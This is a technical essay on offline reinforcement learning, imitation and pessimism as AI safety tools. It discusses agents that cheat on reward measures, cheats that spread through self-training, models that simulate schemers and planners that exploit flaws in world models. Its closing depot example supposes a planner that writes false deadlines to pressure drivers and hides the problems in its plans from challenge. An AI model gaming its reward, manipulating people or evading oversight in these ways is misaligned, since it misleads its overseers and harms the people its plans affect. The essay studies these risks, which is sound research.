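Exponential weighting turns out to be the same thing as a standard form of reinforcement learning. Developers of language models often train them to maximise a reward $r$, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$ over the new policy's outputs, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

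$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(x) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into $J$ cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so no other policy does as well.

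A return-conditioned model can produce this policy without any reward maximisation in training. Ordinary code picks a target return $R$ with probability proportional to $P(R)\,e^{R/\beta}$, where $P(R)$ is how often that return appears in the records, and then conditions the model on $R$. Two agents trained very differently can therefore behave identically, so an agent is not safer just because it is called an imitator.

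This equivalence assumes that a plan always earns the same reward. When chance also matters, as it does with the memos, the two methods separate. Counting success as 1 and failure as 0, they write alarming memos this often:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Weighting recorded outcomes | Maximising expected success with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 80% |
| 0.02 | 57% | 99.9% |

The most that weighting the outcomes can do is ask the planner for success every time. The planner would then write alarming memos 57% of the time, because 57% of successes followed them. Penalised maximisation compares the average results of the two kinds of memo, so the share of alarming memos approaches 100% as the penalty shrinks.

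The lower figure is not always safer. A commenter on Marks's essay pointed out that exponential weighting makes an agent act optimistically, as though the world will respond in the most favourable way. If a rare jackpot replaced the simple success, the agent would gamble, like the Decision Transformer in the previous section.

### Where human restraint runs out

The protection depends on the people in the records behaving well, and in some offices they may routinely write alarming memos. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, raises the same problem for quantilizers, since someone has to supply the trusted distribution and choose the acceptable risk. Lowering $q$ seems to improve performance but increase the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails.

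Imitation may also provide little restraint in situations the records do not cover. In the comments, one critic argued that a model trained on people who avoid vases might behave wildly once it got too close to one. Marks agreed that this was a problem, but noted that image and language models given nonsense still tended to produce normal-looking output. Marks called this weak evidence that imitators would behave normally in unfamiliar situations, and later work suggests otherwise.

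Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied reward maximisers that have to stay close to a predictive model of trusted people. In a new situation, a careful predictor has to give some probability to things those people would never do, because it cannot yet rule them out, and a reward maximiser can then seek those things out. Cohen and colleagues prove that, after an unprecedented event, some policy gets nearly the maximum reward while staying fairly close to the predictor. The policy's distance from the predictor depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, not on how safe the people were or how long the agent goes on acting. More data helps only very slowly, by making new events more complicated to describe.

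In an experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Its total KL divergence from the original model was capped. With a cap of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, because a silent student counted as neutral and earned the teacher half the maximum reward. With a cap of 10, it was silent much of the time. A judge model preferred the original teacher to the trained one in 89% of comparisons at the higher cap and 85% at the lower.

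This result applies most directly to exponential weighting. Picking from the top 10% of episodes keeps the KL divergence from the original model to at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, well below either budget. If the model is asked for a score that nobody has achieved, this limit doesn't apply, and its response depends on how it generalises.

Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If one of those models is correct, the imitator is never more likely to take an action than the person would be. But nobody knows how to compute this efficiently, and the imitator would sometimes have to stop and wait for a human.

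### How quickly could a cheat spread?

Training an agent on its own attempts weakens its link to human behaviour. Marks accepts that an agent trained this way for long enough could come to treat cheating as normal, but he expects the change to be slow enough for people to notice. Suppose the agent keeps its last 10,000 episodes as training data, is conditioned on a top 5% score and cheats once by accident. The top 5% then contains 500 episodes, 499 of them honest, so a model that always cheated would predict them badly.

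A critic replied that a capable model could learn from that one episode that far higher scores are possible and switch immediately, and that it might even take control of its surroundings to make sure it hit its target. Marks answered that the critic had misunderstood the training, since the model imitates past episodes with the requested score rather than doing whatever makes that score most likely. Ordinary code also chooses the target from the stored scores, so the model does not have to guess what counts as the top 5%.

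Marks seems to be right about the training objective, but cheating could still become common fairly quickly. A model that fits the 500 episodes perfectly will cheat in 0.2% of the next 10,000, or 20 times. If every episode with cheating gets into the top 5%, the model will cheat in 4% of the following 10,000 episodes and 80% of the 10,000 after that. People would have 420 examples to catch before cheating became the usual behaviour, which is plenty if someone is checking and the cheating is easy to recognise.

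### Imitating an agent that has goals

People pursue goals, so a good model of people has to produce goal-directed behaviour. If it predicts people by planning several steps ahead, it contains a planner. Marks concedes that generative modelling leaves many worries about acquired goals unsolved, including that the model may only pretend to share its developers' aims. Even if the goal comes from the request and disappears when the request changes, a model simulating a schemer does as much damage during the simulation as a model that is itself scheming.

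Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, defended conditioning later in 2022 on narrower grounds. Reinforcement learning from human ratings teaches a language model to produce whatever gets the best rating, even by exploiting the raters' biases. A model asked for a rating that is high but still common should exploit those biases less and give more varied answers. Steiner was much less confident about agents that act in the real world, where variety matters less. Exploitation also grows as the requested score becomes more extreme, because the highest-scoring policies are the dangerous ones, whichever method finds them.

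*Decision Transformer Interpretability* gives a little evidence about what the requested score does inside a model. Joseph Bloom examined the components of a single-layer Decision Transformer trained on games in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal square. The agent earned up to 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for hitting a wall or a moving obstacle. When the requested score was 0.9, the model went to the goal. At 0, it avoided both the goal and the obstacles until time ran out, and at −1, it walked into obstacles. Disabling one component made it hit obstacles even when the requested score was 0.9, and disabling another made it enter the goal from above when the requested score was −1.

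So the same network can pursue opposite outcomes depending on one input, which fits the hopeful view. But some of its habits didn't change with the request. The model avoided walls even when asked for −1, the score for hitting one, and it tended to go round the grid clockwise. Bloom considers this weak evidence about larger models. The training games also came from a reinforcement learner, so they contained no human restraint to imitate.

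### Which of the experiments have people run?

Marks proposed testing whether these agents cheat in small grid worlds after learning from people who don't. In one grid world, which *Parenting* (2019) also uses, an agent has to water tomato plants but can step into a bucket that makes the whole garden look watered. In another, the fastest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, and the box can't be moved out again. Nobody appears to have published these tests with return-conditioned agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests of language-model agents in the same family of environments. In one set of tomato-watering runs, the agents averaged 7.33 points on the visible score but 3.51 on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted.

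Marks also wanted to know whether the agents would overfit a fixed reward model when summarising text, and whether they would find a known exploit in the video game Q*bert. The method closest to the percentile version is *Quark* (2022), which sorts a language model's outputs into reward bands, trains the model on them and then asks it for outputs in the top band. During training, it adds the model's new outputs to the data and applies a KL penalty. Quark is meant to remove faults such as toxic language, not to test whether an agent discovers cheats.

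An older experiment comes closer to the central claim. In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) ranked recorded human play in three games by a flawed score and trained networks, called quantilizers, to imitate the top fraction. The flaws allowed cheating. In a pinball game, for example, a player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Reinforcement learners cheated in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than them by the designers' real standard. But compared with networks that imitated all the human play, the quantilizers were clearly better in only one game, using the top 1%, and somewhat worse in the other two. Most of the safety seems to have come from the human data, and selecting for high scores added little.

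The other half of the comparison has more recent support. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of language models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of cheating by 32% to 170%. It did not compare reinforcement learning with conditioning on a high score.

Researchers have done more work on performance. Marks hoped that an imitator could catch up with reward maximisers by training longer on its own attempts. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, found that this approach works poorly when the original records contain mostly low scores. The model learns how the action changes with the requested return, but to improve, it must learn how the return changes with the action. Adding a reward-maximising term to the training helped.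 Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, dropped imitation from the online stage and outperformed the earlier online versions. Both papers improved performance with the kind of training that Marks expected to ruin the safety advantages of imitation.

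## The tandem experiment: what a learner loses by never acting

A model that trains on its own attempts gets feedback on its own choices as well as more data. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) separated these benefits by training two agents on the same data while letting only one act.

The design comes from a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. They coupled two young animals so that both saw the same scenes, but only one controlled where the pair went, and only that one learned to see properly. The computer version pairs an active agent with a passive one. The active agent plays an Atari game and stores its most recent million steps. Both agents train on the same batches of those steps, in the same order and with the same update rule. Their networks have the same architecture and differ only in their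 random starting weights. The passive agent plays only when the researchers test it, and it never learns from the tests.

Both agents were Double DQNs, a standard kind of value learner, and chose the joystick action with the highest estimated value except for a small share of random moves. After up to 200 million steps per game, the passive agent was generally far behind, although the active agent had learned to play well from the same data. The researchers found the same effect across 57 Atari games, and also with other agents and on simpler control tasks. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) later reproduced it with two different optimisers.

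Ostrovski and colleagues plot the gap for each game without giving an overall figure. They also report that, halfway through training, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of recorded situations, on average. They disagreed mainly about actions that the active agent rarely took. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates kept growing. Pong was an exception to the poor results, probably because it has only three actions and a wrong one often does no lasting harm.

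### The highest of ten guesses

Suppose a situation offers eleven actions and the records contain only one of them. The network still gives an estimate for each of the other ten, by generalising from what it has seen. Let all ten have a true value of 0, and let the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors $\epsilon_i$ with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of them is not:

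$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \le 10} \epsilon_i\right] \approx 1.54$$

If the recorded action is worth 1 and the network estimates this correctly, the learner will still choose a worthless action instead about 82% of the time. With 100 unrecorded actions, the expected maximum of their estimated values rises to 2.51, so more options make the problem worse.

An online learner soon recovers. It tries the action that looks best, gets 0 and lowers its estimate. On average only 1.6 of the ten actions look better than the good one, so it needs only a couple of these tries to return to the good action. The offline learner never tries the actions it overestimates, so nothing corrects its estimates.

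This bias does not depend on neural networks or normal distributions. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies it in randomised experiments, derives it from Jensen's inequality. For two unbiased estimates $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat\mu_1, \hat\mu_2)] \ge \max(\mu_1, \mu_2)$$

because the maximum is a convex function.

Value learning can also pass the error backwards through bootstrapping, which means training on its own estimates for the next situation. Suppose every true value is 0 and the network estimates that unrecorded actions are worth about as much as the recorded one, again with errors of standard deviation 1. The estimated value is then 1.54 at the last step, 3.08 at the step before it, and 7.7 five steps from the end.

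### Separating the suspected causes

Bootstrapping was therefore an obvious possible cause, and Ostrovski and colleagues tested it by training the passive network on targets computed from the active network's estimates, so that both networks received the same targets for the same situations. The passive network no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but the passive agent still learned properly only in the easiest games. Bootstrapping makes the errors larger but is not their main cause.

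In the forked version of the experiment, the researchers trained one agent normally for part of the run and then copied it, so both agents started with the same weights. The original stopped learning but went on playing, and the copy trained on those games. The copy therefore began as a skilled player, with data from the same policy it was already following. Its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. Training it on the original's last million stored steps instead, which came from many slightly different policies, only slowed the collapse.

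The researchers then removed bootstrapping from the forked version and trained the copy to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action. It learned to predict these totals well, but an agent that chose the action with the highest prediction did as badly as before, because the copy's predictions for rarely recorded actions were still wrong. A low error on the recorded data is therefore weak evidence that the resulting decisions will be good.

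*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a stylised example of the same problem. The model is accurate and calibrated on past data, the past choices were random, and the analyst checks the result on separate data. The treatment that looks best can still have a predicted outcome of at least half the maximum possible and actually achieve nothing, because the optimiser chooses from the region where data are sparse.

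The second possible cause was gaps in the data. When the active agent made more random moves, the passive agent did better relative to it, since the records then included the results of unusual actions. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, made no substantial difference. Giving the passive agent a larger store of past steps mostly delayed its decline. Other researchers had trained good Atari agents offline from all 200 million steps of a training run, and Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the much larger dataset explains those better results.

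The third possible cause was function approximation, which means using a network that generalises instead of a table with a separate entry for every situation and action. Errors about unrecorded actions can disappear with a table and enough data, but training a network for longer on the same data made the passive agent worse. When the passive agent shared all but the last layer of the active agent's network and trained only its own last layer, it played as well as the active agent. The researchers also varied the size of the networks, but the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether wider or deeper networks reduce the gap between the two agents.

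They conclude that gaps in the data and the network's generalisation together cause the failure. They also conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless something strongly restrains it. This conjecture goes further than their evidence, most of which comes from one kind of learner without the safeguards that offline methods normally use. The evidence does show that ordinary value learning cannot simply be switched from a learner's own live experience to records of another agent's experience.

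### How fast errors can grow with the length of a plan

Imitation avoids the maximum over guesses, but its errors can still grow with the square of the number of steps, $H$, even when every recorded action is right. In the worst case behind the bound from Levine and colleagues, every action after the first mistake is wrong too. With an error rate of $\epsilon$ in familiar situations, the expected number of mistakes is then

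$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right] \approx \frac{\epsilon H^2}{2} \quad \text{when } \epsilon H \text{ is small}$$

With a 1% error rate, this gives 0.53 mistakes over 10 steps and 1.97 over 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. If the learner can always return to a familiar situation within $k$ steps, the total is at most about $k\epsilon H$, which grows only in proportion to the length. A delivery plan is therefore much safer when drivers can recover from a wrong turn than when one wrong turn ruins the rest of the day.

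For learners that use rewards, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient $C^*$ if the number of situations is finite and the method discounts high estimates based on little data. A learner that doesn't discount them needs more data, because the records must also cover bad policies that it might mistakenly rate highly.

$C^*$ can be enormous. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two buttons. A wrong button ends the attempt with nothing, and 20 right ones earn a reward. An online learner can find the whole sequence after at most 20 failures, since each failure reveals one right button. If the records instead come from someone pressing buttons at random, the recorded player makes the last right choice once in $2^{20}$ attempts on average. The best policy makes it every time, so $C^*$ is about a million. A thousand recorded attempts would typically reveal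 the first ten or so right buttons, and the learner would have about a one in a thousand chance of guessing the rest correctly.

Good coverage may not be enough either if the learner has to generalise. Ostrovski and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Ruosong Wang, Dean Foster and Sham Kakade about learners that describe each situation and action by a list of known features. The proof assumes that the value of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of those features, and that the records vary widely in every feature. Both assumptions help the learner, but in some problems, estimating the value of a single given policy still takes a number of records that grows exponentially with $H$.

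This happens because an error can grow each time the learner extrapolates. If the error doubles with every step back from the end, ten steps multiply it by about 1,000. Averaging over $n$ records shrinks a random error only by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so cancelling that growth takes about a million times as many records. This is a worst-case result, and many practical problems may be far easier. Stronger assumptions about the data would rule out the worst case, but Ostrovski and colleagues note that these assumptions do not usually hold in practice.

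### How search finds a world model's mistakes

Instead of learning values directly, some planners use the records to train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and then search for a plan that works well in it. The planner that LawZero's Predictor would make possible would work in a similar way. *World Models* (2018) warned that a controller could exploit flaws in the model that do not exist in the real environment. Training such a model offline can therefore still be risky, even though the way the world responds does not depend on who is acting.

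*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a simulated maze that a four-legged robot has to cross. Its world model predicts how far a short sequence of movements will leave the robot from its current target. A search procedure starts from random plans and adjusts them step by step to reduce the predicted distance. Because the maze was simulated, the researchers could save the exact state at 720 points, run the plans from there and measure the true distance.

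That distance, in the model's own units, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps of the search. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90, although the predicted distance kept falling. The model's optimism, which is the true distance minus the predicted one, nearly doubled from 8.6 to 16.7. If $C$ is the true cost of plan $a$ and $\epsilon$ the model's optimism about it, the search moves in the direction

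$$-\nabla_a C_{\text{pred}}(a) = -\nabla_a C(a) + \nabla_a \epsilon(a)$$

The first term improves the plan, while the second increases the model's error about it. The second term can dominate once the plan is hard to improve.

The same world model was much better at comparing plans from elsewhere. At 300 saved states, Liu and colleagues gave it eight plans from each of three sources and carried them all out. A rank correlation of 1 means the model put the plans in the right order, and choosing at random finds the best of the eight 12.5% of the time.

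| Source of the plans | Rank correlation with true results | Found the best plan | True distance after the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search against the world model | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 |
| Recorded movements from similar situations | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| Generator trained on the records and given the target | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 |

After a long search had optimised plans against the model, it could no longer separate good plans from bad ones. It ranked recorded movements most accurately, but those had the worst results because nobody had chosen them for the current target. The generator's plans were a better compromise. When the model picked from 100 of them without any search, the distance fell to 20.2, lower than at any search length tested. Like a quantilizer, this method chooses among plausible plans instead of looking for the most extreme one.

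*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some disagreement of this kind is almost unavoidable. It calls a model exploitable if there are two policies that the model ranks in one order and reality in the other:

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected return. The proof assumes finite numbers of situations and actions. If the planner may choose any policy, including ones that change over time, then every model that ranks policies imperfectly is exploitable, unless it or reality gives all policies the same score. Much the same holds for large sets of policies that do not change over time. The theorem does not say how much a planner would lose, and a reversal between two nearly equal policies hardly matters. The paper also shows that reversals above a chosen size cannot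 occur if the planner looks only a short enough distance ahead.

The damage is sometimes small. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns when its planner swung up a simulated two-link pendulum. The paper suggests this was because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. Replanning is compatible with the safety argument for fixed data, because observing the current situation changes the next plan but not the training.

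### How much experience of its own a learner needs

Ostrovski and colleagues also let the passive agent play and mixed its games into its training data. When those games made up 10% to 20% of the data, the passive agent closed much of the gap with the active agent, and when they made up half, it did as well.

*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) reports a version of the experiment on 55 Atari games. The passive agent produced a tenth of the gameplay, and both agents trained on the same mixture. The passive agent still did clearly worse, which fits the earlier result, where the same share reduced the gap without closing it.

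A smaller share was enough for agents that use world models. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the tandem experiment on 31 simulated robot tasks and small video games, with agents that learn to act entirely inside a learned world model. They also trained an ordinary offline agent, which had all the active agent's data from the start. Both kinds of passive agent usually did worse than the active one, although the ordinary offline agent sometimes learned faster at first.

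In a toy maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The places along its final route had a median of 650 visits in the data, compared with 54.5 for the ordinary offline agent and 37 for the tandem agent. Once those two left familiar places, the world model's predictions became unreliable, so the agents took worse actions and ended up in still less familiar places. At one point the model's picture of the maze showed the offline agent close to the goal when it was far away.

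Giving the tandem agent the active agent's world model throughout training nearly removed the gap between them in a hopping task, but a large gap remained in a task with a four-legged robot. A policy trained inside an accurate model can therefore still perform poorly.

When Chen and colleagues let the ordinary offline agent collect 10% of its data itself, it generally caught up with the active agent. They then had it collect data only when the world model's error on the agent's current path was more than 1.35 times its error on the stored data. The agent performed similarly while collecting an average of 5.67% of its data itself, although checking the rule also meant running the agent regularly.

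In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a robot arm's world model wrongly predicted that a cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. Extra search, however much, would not have corrected this error. The researchers ran the planner, added the results, including its failures, to the world model's training data, and retrained the planner. On the harder version of the task, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another.

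All these repairs rely on feedback from the learner's own plans, which the safety argument rules out. At the parcel depot, even a 10% share would mean using the planner's plans instead of the dispatchers' one day in ten. Many developers accept such feedback anyway. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, describe a standard procedure in which developers train several policies offline, choose the most promising and improve it through limited use. They warn that policies trained offline can perform arbitrarily badly in the real environment, and that the later training sometimes makes them worse.

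Experiments by others can replace part of the missing experience. Chen and colleagues had an active agent collect data by seeking out situations that its world model predicted poorly, regardless of reward. Offline agents trained on these data generally did better than the agent that collected them, and on some tasks they matched an online agent trained for the task itself. On two hard tasks, pure exploration collected too much irrelevant data, though rewarding both exploration and success worked better on one of them. Records from the second half of an active agent's training, when it was already skilled, gave worse results than records from all of its training. A depot that wanted to train its planner without trying the planner's own plans could therefore ask dispatchers to try unusual plans now and then and to record the failures.

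People can also correct a world model without carrying out any plans. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing them pairs of imagined sequences and asking which is more physically realistic. Asking which is more successful could reward a plan that succeeds by walking through a wall. The method asks mostly about situations where the model is uncertain. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%. These tests measured predictions, not whether planners then did better, and similar comparisons would be much harder to make about how drivers will react to a deadline, for example. The more common approach is pessimism, which leaves the gaps in the records unfilled and gives low scores to plans that depend on them.

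## Offline learners trained with wrong rewards: how pessimism keeps them near the data

Conservative Q-learning, the method behind the *Overcooked* agent, is a standard form of pessimism. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* to stop learners from choosing actions whose values they have estimated without enough data. The effect of pessimism can be so strong that some learners perform well even when trained with a meaningless reward. This matters for the question of incentives because something other than the reward must be shaping their behavior.

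### How the loss treats recorded and unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning chooses its value estimates $Q$ to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the recorded reward plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. As in ordinary value learning, the squared term fits the estimates to recorded results, so it has no direct effect on unrecorded actions.

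The other two terms make the learner pessimistic, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. The logarithm of the sum is close to the highest estimate in a situation, so minimising it lowers the estimates for whichever actions currently look best, recorded or not. The term after it has a minus sign, so it raises the estimates for recorded actions, especially common ones. For a common action, the two effects roughly cancel. If an action is missing from the records, its estimate is only lowered, until the action no longer looks attractive.

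Without the upward push, every estimate is a lower bound on the true value, but Levine and colleagues note that this version underestimates too much. With the upward push, some individual estimates can be too high, and only the estimate of the policy's average value is guaranteed to be a lower bound, if $\alpha$ is large enough.

Suppose the parcel depot's dispatchers started the vans early on 10% of days and delivered an average of 90 parcels on time, against 80 on ordinary days. In a slightly simpler version of the loss, where the downward push falls on the planner's own choices, the estimate for a one-day plan is

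$$Q(a) = r(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

Take $\alpha = 5$ and a planner that chooses each plan half the time. It values the early start at $90 - 5 \times 4 = 70$ and the ordinary plan at about 82, so the better plan looks worse. Kumar and colleagues prove that the best policy under these estimates maximises the recorded return minus a penalty:

$$\alpha \sum_a \pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

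For the depot, that policy starts the vans early on 19% of days. With $\alpha = 50$ the figure is 11%, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 100%.

An older approach constrains the policy rather than changing the value estimates, for example by limiting the policy's KL divergence from the behaviour policy. Most such methods need a model of the behaviour policy, which is hard to learn when many dispatchers of different skill wrote the plans. Conservative Q-learning doesn't need one. On records that mixed random and expert control of a simulated two-legged walker, it scored 91.1, while the best policy-constraint method scored 2.7.

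The two approaches are related, since the penalty above is itself a distance from the behaviour policy. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies it as the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence and reports that conservative Q-learning does worse as the share of random play in the records grows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents both approaches as current, along with implicit Q-learning, which learns values only from recorded actions and so never has to estimate the values of other actions.

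### Rewards replaced by zero or reversed

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on data with wrong rewards. To make the rewards wrong, they set them all to zero, drew them at random or reversed their signs. They used five algorithms: conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning, the Decision Transformer, and ATAC and PSPI, two algorithms proven to be pessimistic. They tested the agents on 15 datasets from three simulated robots in the D4RL benchmark and on 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark.

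One of the robots is the hopper, a single leg that should move forward as fast as possible without falling. The table gives ATAC's scores for the hopper and for the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner whose episodes never end early. An expert scores about 100.

| Records | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, moderately skilled | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
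| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, many policies of varying skill | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, moderate and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |

In the first row, the agent trained on reversed rewards did better than the one trained on the true reward. It also stayed upright for an average of 998 out of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the records.

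The effect weakens in the third row, where the records contain many different ways to stay upright, some much better than others. It disappears in the fourth row, half-cheetah, where every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality. There, the agent trained with wrong rewards did worse than a plain imitator.

Conservative Q-learning gave mixed results. On the moderately skilled hopper records, it scored 89.0 with reversed rewards and 85.0 with true ones, but only 55.0 with zero rewards. On similar walker records, it fell from 81.4 with true rewards to 2.0 with zero rewards. That drop may have come from a change to the data rather than from the wrong reward. In the records with false rewards, Li and colleagues had also deleted the steps where the robot fell, and when they deleted those steps but kept the true rewards, the score was 2.1.

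The Decision Transformer scored between 62 and 64 on the records of a moderately skilled hopper, whichever reward it was trained with. This is less surprising, because most of what it imitates doesn't depend on the reward labels.

In the robot-arm tasks, ATAC and PSPI trained with wrong rewards mostly matched, roughly, or beat imitation. In peg insertion, ATAC succeeded 92% of the time with reversed rewards, 82% with true rewards and 58% when it only imitated the recordings. But Li and colleagues had changed the environment to end each episode on success, and they say the original recordings, which all had the same length, would not generally have produced this effect.

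They also tuned the strength of the pessimism for each dataset and each false reward by running trial agents and comparing their *true* scores. A developer who had only the wrong reward could not do this, and the tuning itself counts as feedback from the agents' own behaviour. So the experiments show that a suitable degree of pessimism can make up for a wrong reward on some datasets, but not that a developer could find that degree from the data alone.

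### Why staying near the data was enough

With a reversed reward, ATAC and PSPI could still learn to keep the hopper upright if the falls are deleted from the records. Suppose the hopper loses one point for each step upright and the discount factor is 0.99. Staying upright forever then has a value of $-(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = -100$, so an ordinary learner would make the hopper fall at once to stop the losses. But with the falls deleted, falling leads outside the records, and ATAC and PSPI could value such a future as low as −200, which would make staying upright the better choice.

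Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. The name is a little misleading, because the learner avoids leaving the data, which for the hopper happens to mean falling over. Imitation does not have the same effect. An imitator can copy a recorded action that leads, several steps later, to a state where the recordings stop. A pessimistic value learner gives that state a low value, which also lowers its estimate of the earlier action.

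Formally, a sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves as though it were solving a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to never leaving the support of } \mu$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the file and $\mu$ the distribution of recorded situations and actions. Whether this leads to good behaviour depends on the records. Li and colleagues call $\mu$ $\frac1\epsilon$-positively biased for a class $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ of possible rewards if, for all $\delta \ge 0$,

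$$\max_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal R}}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)}\big[J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi)\big] \le \epsilon + O(\delta)$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, and $\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)$ contains the policies that solve the constrained problem to within $\delta$. In words, every policy that stays near the data and scores well on the wrong reward must also be nearly optimal under the true one. If the records also cover what the best policy would do, then by the theorem a pessimistic learner will be nearly optimal and will rarely leave the data.

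The hopper records roughly meet this condition. Recording stopped whenever the robot fell, so the long episodes were mostly the good ones. Records made by an optimal policy meet it exactly. The proofs cover ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, but not conservative Q-learning.

The result suggests a simple safety measure: delete the dangerous steps from the training data and rely on pessimism to keep the agent near what remains. Li and colleagues tried this with ATAC on 16 simulated navigation tasks. The agent stayed within the cost limit on nine of them, while the best specialised safety method for each task did so on seven. But on the four tasks that involved circling, the agent's costs were roughly three to six times the limit.

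### What pessimism does to influence over executors

At the depot, pessimism would discourage a planner from inventing new ways to pressure drivers. If no dispatcher ever threatened to cut a driver's pay, a plan containing that threat gets a low score however well it might work. But pessimism does not stop a planner from combining recorded actions in new ways, as the *Overcooked* plate strategy showed.

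Pessimism protects much less against forms of influence that are already in the records. In the depot's file, dispatchers wrote false deadlines on 10% of days, and a very good day was 30 percentage points more likely on those days. If a very good day counts as 1 and $\alpha = 0.05$, the planner writes false deadlines on 37% of mornings under the penalty above, and on every morning without it. If the dispatchers had written them on half of all days, even the pessimistic planner would write them every morning.

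Changing the reward may not help either. Suppose 98% of the recorded plans carried false deadlines, and the developers relabelled the outcomes so that honest plans scored 0.3 higher. With the same $\alpha$, the planner would still write false deadlines on 92% of mornings, because it stays close to the recorded plans and so few of them are honest. Li and colleagues similarly warn that a different reward cannot easily correct social biases in data.

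The wrong-reward results also suggest that pessimism can create an unintended incentive. A pessimistic planner tends to choose plans that lead to futures like those in its records, including in how the people carrying out the plans behave. Suppose that whenever a driver challenged a plan, a manager took over for the rest of the week and the recording stopped. The planner would then tend to avoid plans that lead to challenges, even with a reward of zero. It might do this by writing better plans or by making their problems harder to notice. The same mechanism kept the hopper upright, but nobody appears to have tested whether it has this effect on planners.

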